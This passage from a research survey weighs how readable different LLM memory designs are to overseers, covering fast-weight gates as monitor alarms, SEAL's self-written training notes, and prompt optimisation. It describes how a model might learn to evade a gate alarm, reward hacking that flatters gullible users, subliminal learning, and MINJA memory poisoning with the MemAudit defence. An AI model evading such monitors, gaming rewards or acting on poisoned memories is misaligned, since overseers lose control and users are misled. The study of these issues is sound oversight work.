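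With a Qwen2.5 model of 0.5 billion parameters and a 128,000-token document, the module found a planted item 96% of the time. Searching the document and putting the relevant passages in the prompt gave 89%, and putting the whole document in the prompt gave 28%. The last comparison favors the module because the model was built for at most 32,000 tokens. At that length, the full prompt scored 94% and the module 100%. At 128,000 tokens, the module cut peak GPU memory from 7.07 to 1.41 gigabytes and computation by 81%.

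This saving removes the part of attention that was useful to an overseer. The attention weights still show how strongly the model attends to each word of the question, but everything from the document arrives as unlabelled vectors. The design does allow a clean check, because the model's original weights never change. The overseer can detach the module to restore the original model, then ask it the same question without the document or with selected passages in its prompt.

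### When the model ignores its weight memory

A model with two memories may learn to use only one. Zhao and Jones added their slot memory, FwPKM, to models with full attention in every layer or in every fourth layer. The gates that mix in the retrieved slots settled near zero, and predictions barely improved. Attention could already reach everything in the 4,000-token training texts, so learning to use the slots would have helped little during training.

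To change this, Zhao and Jones limited attention to a 512-token window with probability 0.9 during training. The models then usually had to find older text some other way, and their gates opened more often. Perplexity hardly changed, but models with higher gate values gained more from rereading a text before answering questions about it.

A developer who cares most about oversight could instead leave attention unrestricted in training, so that the model relies on its readable memory. But a weight memory the model doesn't use is hardly worth having, and the full-attention models in this study got rapidly worse at retrieval on texts longer than those in training. Gates near zero on the slot memory also don't show whether the model uses its other fast weights. In the models with attention in every fourth layer, the remaining layers were Gated DeltaNet layers, whose recurrent states stayed in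 use.

One compromise would be a small penalty for opening the gate, which would encourage the model to use attention for text within reach and the slots only for older text. Zhao and Jones did not try this, so its effect on performance is unknown.

Fine-tuning may also shift the balance between the two kinds of memory. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a hybrid on written reasoning can break its recall of distant text, which depends heavily on a limited set of attention layers. After each round of fine-tuning, developers should therefore repeat any test of which memory the model relies on.

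### Gates as a cheap alarm

A gate such as FwPKM's gives an overseer one number per token and layer. Recording these numbers for three layers and a million tokens takes about 12 megabytes. The gate scales how strongly a token reads from and writes to the slots, so a value near zero means the token does little of either. When the value is high, an overseer could pause the model and run a check that takes more compute, such as looking up the source labels of the retrieved slots or resetting the memory in a copy of the model.

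The gate alone can mislead, however. Compared with passing on only the token's own value v, mixing in the retrieved vector r changes the result by

g r + (1 - g)v - v = g(r - v)

The length of g(r - v) is a better alarm than the gate g alone, because the gate's effect also depends on how much r and v differ. A gate of 0.9 has no effect if r and v are the same, and a gate of 0.05 has a larger effect than a gate of 0.9 if the difference between r and v is 20 times as large. The length takes little extra computation because the layer has already computed g, r and v.

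The alarm also needs a separate threshold for each layer. On the encyclopedia article described earlier, an alarm on the lower layer's gate would have sounded almost constantly, and one on the upper layer's gate would have gone off mainly at harmless names. Comparing each gate value with what is normal for that kind of token would be more informative, as would looking for memory use at unexpected moments, such as when an agent chooses which file to delete.

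In other designs, an overseer has to monitor different signals. When memory vectors sit in the context, as in *MoNe* and the first *Titans* arrangement, the overseer can track the share of attention they receive. In stacked hybrids such as Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3, fast weights handle every token in three quarters of the layers, so an alarm that triggers whenever the memory is used would always be on. An overseer could still look for unusually large memory outputs, but would first need to learn what size is normal.

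Developers should not train a model to avoid setting off its alarm, because the model could learn to combine small gate values with large retrieved vectors, or to move the same content through a layer that has no gate.

### What more attention costs

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 40 layers, ten of which use full attention. *HYPIC* (2026) puts the cache of each attention layer at 256 mebibytes for a text of 128,000 tokens, and the state of each fast-weight layer at one mebibyte. If both figures stayed the same in other mixes of layers, the storage for one such text would be:

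| Attention layers out of 40 | Attention cache | Fast-weight state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 40 MiB |
| 5 | 1.25 GiB | 35 MiB |
| 10 (the actual model) | 2.5 GiB | 30 MiB |
| 20 | 5 GiB | 20 MiB |
| 40 | 10 GiB | None |

The readable cache holds almost 99% of the model's memory by storage. But this share is a poor measure of how much the cache affects the output, because in the swapping experiments the small remainder determined the language of the answer.

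The speed difference is also large for long texts. *Exact Linear Attention* (2026) reports that Kimi Linear, with attention in a quarter of its layers, takes 1.84 milliseconds per generated token at a length of one million tokens, compared with 11.48 milliseconds for a model with attention in every layer.

Quality doesn't simply rise with the amount of attention. Cerruti and colleagues trained models of about 350 million parameters on the same data, and measured how long a training step takes on long texts:

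| Layers | Final loss (lower is better) | Training step at 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 2.349 | 3.37 s |
| Gated DeltaNet, with attention in every third layer | 2.321 | 1.56 s |
| Gated DeltaNet only | 2.397 | 0.96 s |

The mixed model had the lowest loss, so some attention improved quality as well as readability. Using attention everywhere made the model slower and slightly worse. With Kimi Delta Attention, the mixed model's loss was only 0.017 lower than the pure model's, which is too small a difference to rely on because each result comes from one training run.

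Whether to use attention in more than the usual quarter of layers is a closer decision. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) reports that Kimi Linear's developers found three fast-weight layers per attention layer worked best for a given amount of computation, with equal numbers close behind. Moving to equal numbers would therefore reduce quality only slightly, but it would double the cache. It wouldn't make more of the text available, because a single layer of full attention already keeps an entry for every token. It would let an overseer see lookups in more layers and leave fewer layers with opaque memory. In a model whose only attention is sliding-window, by contrast, a longer window does make more text available.

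Commercial developers may well prefer to use extra storage for fast weights rather than for a larger attention cache. *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) started with a three-to-one hybrid and compared doubling its attention cache with making its recurrent states four times as large. The larger states gave better predictions at every text length. The larger cache did better only on recall tasks, where its lead was no bigger than the variation between training runs. At 64,000 tokens, it also needed almost twice as much total memory.

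A developer could also drop the fast weights and use full attention in only some layers. According to *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026), Google's Gemma 4 12B uses full attention in eight of its 48 layers and attention windows of 1,024 tokens in the rest, so its whole memory consists of entries for individual tokens. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (Liu, He and Qiu, 2026) compares this kind of design with fast-weight hybrids in models of up to a billion parameters. The windowed models handled longer texts better after training on short texts only, but the fast-weight hybrids did better after further training on texts of 32,000 tokens. The windows covered only 128 tokens by default, and widening them improved the windowed models' results after the further training.

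## Writing memory as text before it enters the weights

The designs covered so far start with a numerical memory and either try to translate it into words or keep something readable beside it. A developer can instead have the model write its memories as text, which then stays in a file or is used to train the weights. An overseer can read, edit or reject that text before it has any effect. But an overseer who knows what text a model trained on may still not know what the model learned from it.

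### From text files to direct updates

Some agents keep their memory entirely in text. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe agents such as OpenClaw, which run on a user's own computer and store memories in Markdown files that they read and write directly. The weights never change, so an operator can delete a memory by deleting its line in the file. In a fast-weight model, by contrast, the input changes the weights without first being written down as text.

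In *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) argue for an agent that stores experiences outside the model, retrieves them when needed, and occasionally trains the model on them. They argue against relying on stored experiences alone because long contexts take more computation and make models less accurate, and because a model with frozen weights can't adapt to fundamental changes in its work. The stored experiences can be vectors or text, so they are readable only if the developer chooses text.

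Training on the notes makes mistakes harder to undo. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that an operator can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from changed weights. It suggests that regulators could require detailed logs of what a model learned while in use. If the model learns only from text, that text already provides most of the log.

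### When the saved text is a full record

The text accounts for every weight change if all changes follow a rule of this form:

W_t = U(W_(t-1), D_t, H_t, s_t)

Here D is the training text, H is the settings, such as the learning rate, s is the random seed, and U is a fixed training procedure. Anyone with the starting weights, U, and every D, H and s in order can rebuild the current weights, subject to the same limits on exact replay as write logs.

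*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) shows how easily a system could break this condition. It defines a self-edit as an executable procedure that a system uses to change itself, so a self-edit could in principle be any code. A model that wrote its own update code might download data or change its own settings, and the operator would have to save all of that too. In practice, the paper lets the model write only training data and settings, and keeps U fixed.

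Some training methods also use information that the text doesn't contain. In distillation, a model learns from the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next token. The text contains only one token at each position, so the operator must save the teacher as well. The text would also be an incomplete record if fast-weight layers persisted between sessions, because those layers would change with everything the model reads, not only its notes.

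Saved input determines a fast-weight model's writes in much the same way, but the selection of what to store happens inside the weights. A model that writes notes makes at least part of that selection in words. If it reads 50 pages and its notes contain one instruction from page 31, an overseer can see that selection by reading the notes, without a probe.

### How SEAL trains on its own notes

The best-known system of this kind is SEAL, which Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, tested on passages from SQuAD, a set of reading questions. For each passage:

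1. The model reads the passage and writes a list of implications, which may be inferences or restatements.
2. The system splits the list into lines and trains a LoRA adapter on them, normally for ten rounds.
3. The adapted model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a high score, then teaches the model to write better notes. In each round the model wrote five sets of notes for each of 50 passages. The researchers trained on every set three times, kept the set for each passage that led to the most correct answers, and trained the note-writing model to produce notes like it. Two rounds were enough for these results with Qwen2.5-7B:

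| What the model trained on | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own notes, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and its own notes, after reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone taught the model almost nothing, so the restatements matter a great deal. But even after training on the best notes, the model answered fewer than half the questions correctly. Zweiger and colleagues chose these passages because the model understands them well when they are in its prompt, so for a few short passages, a text file would be both more readable and more accurate.

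The notes are also a poor guide to what the model still remembers. When Zweiger and colleagues trained one model on a series of passages, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell. An overseer with the complete notes would know everything the model had studied, but would have to test the model to find out what it had retained.

In a second experiment, SEAL's text contained only training settings. A model with one billion parameters saw a few examples of a visual puzzle and filled in a form that set the learning rate, the number of training rounds, and whether to add variations such as rotated or flipped grids. After reinforcement learning, 72.5% of its forms led to a correct solution, compared with 20% before. The test used only eight puzzles, all chosen because training could solve them. Someone with the form and the puzzle examples could repeat the update, but the form doesn't describe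 the rule the model learned.

The two rounds of reinforcement learning on the SQuAD passages took about six hours each on two H100 GPUs, or roughly 24 GPU-hours in total. Training on one set of notes and testing the result took 30 to 45 seconds. An agent that did this after every 4,096 tokens would spend two to three hours on updates over a million tokens. At this speed, text-first learning could replace a memory that carries over between sessions, but it is too slow to replace one that has to change while the model reads.

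SEAL's reward depends only on how well the adapted model answers, so nothing keeps its notes readable. In the published example, the notes became longer and more detailed during training, which is good for an overseer. With much more training, however, they might drift toward wording that has a useful effect on the weights but makes little sense to people. A developer could reduce this risk by having a separate, fixed model write the notes.

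### Lessons kept in the prompt

Prompt optimisation stores what a system learns in its instructions instead of its weights. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, used GEPA, a method in which one model reads a second model's answers and scores, then rewrites the second model's system prompt to raise its scores.

The experiments tested whether the prompt would reveal reward hacking, meaning strategies that exploit flaws in the scoring. All three test environments had such a flaw. In one, users asked about false or speculative ideas, and the scoring favoured agreement with users whose history showed they followed AI advice uncritically. An optimised prompt spelled out the whole strategy, with instructions to check the user's history, debunk the idea for sceptics and validate it for believers.

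Across the three environments, most prompts that produced frequent hacking described the hacking. Models that learned through reinforcement learning to hack at similar rates mentioned it less consistently in their chains of thought. Removing the hacking instructions from a prompt generally reduced hacking and improved performance on the real task. A person could do this by hand because each run produces only one prompt.

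In two of the three environments, no optimised prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning on the weights. Showing the optimiser examples from a model trained with reinforcement learning closed part of the gap. Biddulph and Carroll suspect that some strategies are hard to put into words, though they also think optimisers could be much better.

The prompt also records only what the optimiser had to add. In an early version of a word game, the model was supposed to criticise its own answers but often left the criticism out, which earned it a higher score. It did this before any optimisation, so the optimiser did not have to add an instruction for it. Text memory likewise does not record what the slow weights already do.

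### Text and weights on the same tasks

Two studies from 2026 suggest that models learn quickly through text memory but have trouble retaining what they learn. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods of teaching Qwen3-8B tool use, then financial question answering, then biology. GEPA, which rewrites the model's prompt, raised the financial score by almost 40%, but nearly all of the gain disappeared during the biology stage. Only one method, a form of distillation that keeps the model close to its previous version, finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

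The ranking was different when the task was to learn facts that had changed on Wikipedia. GEPA did best on the changed facts, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26, and the distillation method's fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. Reinforcement learning on the weights updated facts without this drop, but did badly at predicting share prices from company filings, where the feedback was noisy.

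The study included one fast-weight method, In-Place TTT, whose scores hardly changed from the start. This is weak evidence about fast weights as a lasting memory, because this version reset them after each input.

*From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026) used the same sequence of three tasks. Its own method replaces the single prompt with a repertoire of functions, and a language model selects which ones to use:

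| Method | Gain on tool use | Gain on finance | Gain on biology | Change on earlier tasks after biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evolving prompt (GEPA) | +1.07 | +30.48 | +4.59 | -11.82 |
| Reinforcement learning on the weights | +10.28 | +39.46 | +20.58 | -8.32 |
| Repertoire of functions | +8.60 | +44.58 | +19.52 | -0.31 |

Weight training beat the single prompt on every task and forgot less. The repertoire roughly matched weight training and forgot almost nothing, so much of the prompt's weakness may come from fitting every lesson into one block of text. Its separate entries should also be easier for an overseer to review and remove. When a prompt "forgets", the operator still has the old version and can restore it, but can restore old weights only if someone saved a checkpoint.

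### Four questions about a memory

A memory can be readable in one respect and opaque in another, so "text or weights" is too coarse a distinction for comparing designs. Designs differ in whether the memory is stored in words, whether an overseer can see how the model retrieves it, whether the operator can detach it from the model, and whether the model reasons about it in writing when using it.

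| Memory | Stored in words | Retrieval visible | Detachable | Use visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text files the agent opens | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often |
| Text notes found by comparing vectors | Yes | Only which notes it found | Yes | Often |
| Notes trained into a separate adapter | The notes are, the adapter isn't | No | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Notes trained into the main weights | The notes are, the weights aren't | No | Only by restoring old weights | Not necessarily |
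| Delta-rule memory | No | No | Only as a whole, by a reset | Not necessarily |

Text files do best, but a model can still read a note and act on it without mentioning it in its reasoning. A developer who wants the speed of weights could store each batch of notes in its own adapter, so that the operator can remove one batch without affecting the others.

Adopting text memory early, before anyone knows which kind of memory will work best, may also help keep memory readable. Once developers have built tools that search text memories, share them between agents and use them to find bugs, they would have to rebuild those tools to switch to memory stored in weights. An opaque memory would then have to be much better to justify the work. The readable chain of thought may already be protected in this way, since developers and customers find it useful for reasons other than safety.

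The argument seems sound, but the protection is limited. Developers would have to rebuild their tools only once, while a more capable memory would keep benefiting them. They could also keep their tools and add a memory stored in weights alongside the text, and the overseer would gradually see a smaller share of what the model remembers. So early adoption delays the loss of readable memory, but for how long depends on whether text memory stays competitive.

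### Whether text can be enough

In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Steven Byrnes (2026) argues that written notes can't replace learning, at least when the learning is open-ended. He distinguishes information, such as the latest state of a project, from knowledge, which includes new ways of thinking about a subject. No set of notes, he writes, could turn a 15-year-old into a 35-year-old expert without the 20 years of learning in between.

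Byrnes's main example is a model trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given a linear algebra textbook in its context and asked to extend the subject. He predicts that it would fail because the concepts build on one another. Eigenvectors make no sense without matrix multiplication, which makes no sense without matrices. A human student changes gradually as she reads, so material she couldn't follow last week becomes background knowledge. A model with fixed weights has to work through the whole chain again for every token it produces, with only as many successive steps as it has layers. Byrnes thinks notes don't help, because the model has to process them in the same way as the textbook.

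One commenter replied that written tokens do carry results forward. After working out what a matrix is, the model can write an explanation suited to itself, and its early layers can take in the finished idea instead of deriving it again. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write such explanations and to notice when one isn't working. The commenter also doubted that automating AI research would require learning anything as deep as a new branch of mathematics. *Prosaic Continual Learning* similarly argues that context and stored memories can replace weight updates for most practical purposes.

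Nobody in the exchange had run the experiment. Byrnes's argument is strongest for a chain of new concepts that cannot be compressed into a short explanation. It is much weaker for an agent that has to remember a customer's preferences or the quirks of a code base, and most of what today's agents store looks like this.

His objection also applies only to memory that stays in text. In SEAL the notes change the weights, which is the kind of process he says real learning requires. But he does not believe that a closed system of language models could invent useful new concepts and train them into its own weights. Even if he is wrong about that, the notes would not make what the model learned readable. If a model came to understand linear algebra by training on thousands of its own exercises, the exercises would show what it had studied, but the understanding would exist only in the weights.

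### When readable text has an unexpected effect

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is the clearest demonstration that harmless-looking text can teach a model something the text doesn't state. They told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model on only the answers that contained nothing but numbers. The second model became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal, although an overseer reading the training text would have found no mention of cats.

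Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning is fragile. In the open models they tested, the effect was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One model trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, and in 12.9% when there was no system prompt.

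This is only partly good news for text-first memory. SEAL trains LoRA adapters on text that the model itself wrote, which is close to the conditions of these experiments. An overseer could also easily miss an effect that appears only under one system prompt, because testing the updated model under another prompt would show almost nothing. After each update, the overseer should test the model in the setting in which it trained and will work.

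Ordinary-looking examples can also have effects far beyond their subject, as with the insecure code that made models broadly harmful. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reader could predict such effects from the training data. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. Leading AI models made forecasts from a sample of the data and scored between 0.48 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance.

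A more structured method reached 0.80. One model searched the dataset and wrote a report on its harmful patterns, and another rated how strongly and broadly those patterns pushed toward misbehaviour. A simple formula then combined the ratings with how common each failure usually was and how prone the model was to it before training. Reading the data therefore helps, but not enough to replace testing the trained model. The harmful datasets contained only examples that a safety monitor had missed, so a typical set of notes might be easier to judge.

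Even text that never enters the weights can have surprising effects. *GEPA* (2025) ran its optimiser in reverse to look for damaging additions to a prompt, such as irrelevant trivia, that left the task description intact. With such additions, GPT-5 Mini's success rate on a mathematics competition fell from 76% to 10%. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a prompt change that raised a judge model's approval rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, mostly by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system was no more precise at its actual job of identifying defects. Biddulph and Carroll found that a few prompts still caused some hacking after they removed the main description of it.

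Such surprises are easy to investigate in a prompt, because the operator can delete a sentence and run the task again. Once notes have been trained into the weights, the same test requires retraining from the earlier weights. A trained reader could check what the update taught the model, but the readers tested so far miss too much to give a reliable answer.

### Poisoned, copied and accumulated memories

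Readable memory is also writable, and attackers have exploited this. In the MINJA attack, a user with no access to the memory files talks to an agent in ways that lead it to store a misleading record. The agent later retrieves that record when someone else asks a related question.

Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, search for the responsible records after something has gone wrong. Their system replays the harmful event once for each memory the agent retrieved, leaving that memory out:

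influence = harm in the original run - harm in the run without the memory

It also raises the score of any stored memory that contradicts others on similar subjects. The operator then deletes the memories with the highest combined scores.

In tests where 15–20% of the memories were poisoned, this reduced the attack's success rate on GPT-4o from 70% to 0% for question answering and from 83.3% to 0% for a task that required a series of actions. On DeepSeek, 10% of the question-answering attacks still worked. Deleting the same number of memories at random made little difference.

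The results are impressive, but the test after the clean-up reused the tasks that had exposed the attack. A poisoned record that has not yet caused visible harm would have no influence score, and comparing it with its neighbours might not catch it. Leaving out one memory at a time can also miss two records that support each other, just as blanking one web page at a time can. The method becomes less effective as poisoned records make up more of the memory.

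Text memory can also become unsafe without an attacker. Al-Tawaha and colleagues saved an agent's memory at several points and asked the agent the same questions with each saved copy. As ordinary memories accumulated, the agent more often leaked private details or made other mistakes that it didn't make with an empty memory. In one case, the memory combined two employees' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, into a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000. Someone who read that summary in the memory would probably have seen nothing wrong with it.

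Al-Tawaha and colleagues also trained a monitor that checks which memories the agent retrieved before the agent answers. It caught 97.0% of violations in one test and 98.4% in another, though these figures don't account for false alarms. The monitor needs to see the retrieved memories, and a fast-weight memory has nothing comparable to inspect.

Wahi notes that an instruction in a shared prompt affects every later task that uses the prompt, whereas an instruction in one conversation may spoil only one answer. If agents exchange memory files, clean-up is harder because the operator has to find every copy of a bad record. Attackers can also try to make an agent reveal its stored memories, which they can use immediately because the memories are already in words.

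Once training has written a bad note into the weights, a text search can't find it there. To remove it, the operator must restore earlier weights and train again on the remaining notes. It would be safer to keep new notes in text for a trial period, which the infrequent updates of Dorovatas and colleagues would allow. If an audit finds a poisoned note during that period, the operator can delete it.
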